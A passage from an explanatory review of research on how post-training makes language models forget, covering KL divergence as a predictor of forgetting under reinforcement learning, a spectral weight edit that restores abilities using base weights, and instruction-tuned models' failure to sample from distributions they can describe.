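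These counts compare a model before and after a single stage of training. A typical assistant has also been through supervised training, so the full change from its base model is dense even if the last stage was sparse. The size of a weight change is also a poor predictor of forgetting. In an experiment with small networks by Shenfeld and colleagues, three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, and two measures of change in the hidden states explained 52% and 55%.

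### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The best predictor explained 96% of the variation. It was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task, averaged over the original model's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one. The formula uses no old material. The 96% comes from an experiment on a small network that had learned to classify images of clothing and handwritten digits. The team then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even number, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In language models the same relationship explained 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes only the 96%.

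Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised training or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and used no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on six older benchmarks barely changed under reinforcement learning but fell substantially under supervised training.

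Their explanation is that many different models can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because the model trains on its own answers. Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives a distribution with the smallest KL divergence from that model of any distribution that is always correct. In the email example, suppose "Regards" and "Best" both count as correct. Keeping only those two raises their probabilities from 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.625 and 0.375, a divergence of 0.22 nats. Supervised training on examples that all say "Best" would also make the model correct every time, but with a divergence of 1.20 nats.

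Two further tests support this account. On the digits, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning when the labels followed the correct distribution closest to the original network's. On the science questions, training on only the model's own correct answers worked about as well as also including its wrong ones, so the benefit came from using its own answers. SimPO, which uses a fixed set of good and bad answers, as DPO usually does, behaved like ordinary supervised training. Assistants whose preference training consists of DPO may therefore not get this protection from forgetting.

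The results fit the earlier finding in *Retaining by Doing*, and they make the supervised step a more likely cause of the prediction gap. But Shenfeld and colleagues started from a model that had already been through post-training, so much of any damage to text prediction had probably happened before their experiments began. They measured benchmark scores, not log-loss on documents. They also say they have no mechanistic account of why a larger KL divergence disrupts old knowledge. A model that has moved further from the original forgets more by their measure, but its scores would drop whether the old knowledge was hidden or gone.

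### Repair with the help of the base weights

Another method tries to undo forgetting by editing the weights. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and break the difference for each matrix into simple pieces, as Palit and colleagues did. They assume that a few large pieces contain most of the useful update, while random noise from training is spread over many small ones. For a square matrix, they keep only the pieces larger than about 2.86 times the median size. They then add these pieces to the original weights, without further training or any data.

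Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested the results on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 combinations of model, task and benchmark, 30 got worse by at least three percentage points and 55 improved by at least three. The table compares their edit with a plain weighted average of the old and new weights.

| Result | Spectral edit | Weighted average |
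|---|---|---|
| Share of the losses recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Share of the gains on other benchmarks kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy kept on the trained task | 97.3% | 97.5% |

In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions lowered its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. The spectral edit recovered 87.6% of the loss, which would return the score to about 82%. The weighted average did slightly better in this case, so the spectral edit's main advantage is keeping more of what the model gained.

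Palit and colleagues recovered old facts by removing the largest piece, which Abro and Tahir keep. Both results could be right, although they seem to conflict. The largest piece may contain the shift that all the old facts share, while removing the small pieces may reverse the changes that differ from fact to fact. This is only a guess, since neither team tried the other's edit on its own models.

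Repairing a model in this way doesn't show that it kept the ability, because the repair uses the original weights. Abro and Tahir describe part of the damage as a "removable spectral residue", but removing it also requires those weights. If someone added random noise to every weight of a base model, anyone with a copy of the original could subtract the noise exactly. Someone with only the noisy model couldn't tell which part of each weight was noise, so for them the damage might be effectively permanent.

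How much information an edit takes from the base weights therefore matters. The spectral edit can remove well over a thousand pieces from a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, and describing those pieces takes millions of numbers, so the edit could be putting back much of what training had overwritten. Palit and colleagues' edit also needs the base weights, but for a matrix of that size it uses only about 4,000 numbers derived from them. The readout test uses the base model only for comparison, and everything the RLHF model's readout produces comes from that model's own hidden states or from the readout's training.

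Abro and Tahir's "base" models had also already been aligned, and the damage came from supervised training on narrow tasks. Nobody seems to have applied the edit to the difference between a true base model and the assistant trained from it, and then measured log-loss on documents.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

An assistant may be able to state probabilities that its own outputs don't follow. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose between options with given probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. They measured the error as the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed shares and the target:

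$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

GPT-4o chose A every time, which gave an error of 0.30. Across five such tasks, its average error ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 with eight prompts that asked for one choice at a time. When the prompt asked it to describe the distribution instead, the error was 0.03.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the prompt had already stated the target, so a model could describe it by copying. Survey questions are a better test, and they don't require access to the base weights. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew, an American polling organisation, but not the results. The error was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 invented respondents, and 0.22 when it estimated the whole distribution of answers in one reply. The estimate is still far from exact, but GPT-4o evidently had information about public opinion that its individual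 answers did not reflect.

To find out where the failure comes from, the team compared open models on five sampling tasks:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.540 |
| OLMo 2 base | 0.236 |
| OLMo 2 after supervised training | 0.321 |
| OLMo 2 after DPO | 0.411 |
| OLMo 2 after reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Qwen2.5-Coder is a useful control because its developers trained the same base model on trillions more tokens, mostly not instructions, and it samples slightly better than the base model. So a large amount of further training doesn't by itself cause the failure. In OLMo 2, supervised training and DPO each added about 0.09 to the error, and reinforcement learning added 0.03. Each stage built on the one before, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each method.

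Jang and colleagues also moved gradually from the base weights to the tuned ones. They evaluated models with the weights

$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}})$$

The model is the base model at α = 0 and the tuned one at α = 1, while α = 1.25 extends the weight change past the released model. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1 and 0.519 at α = 1.25. The value at α = 1 is lower than the 0.540 in the table, perhaps because the whole series used one fixed prompt. For OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.317 in the supervised one, and to 0.410 when the same weight change was extended by a quarter.

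The experiment shows that the failure grows with the update, but it can't show whether the old ability is hidden or erased. The error would rise in the same way whether the update gradually hid the ability or gradually overwrote it. Removing the whole update restores good sampling only because it restores the base model.

Choosing between a few labelled options is also very different from predicting a news story, and Jang and colleagues limit their claims to tasks where the goal is to match a distribution over many calls. But their distinction suggests a test for documents. A researcher could show an assistant the beginning of a new article, ask it to write down its probabilities for the next word, and compare their log-loss with that of its ordinary next-token probabilities. If the written probabilities predicted the article better, the assistant would have knowledge about ordinary text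 that its next-token probabilities don't reflect.
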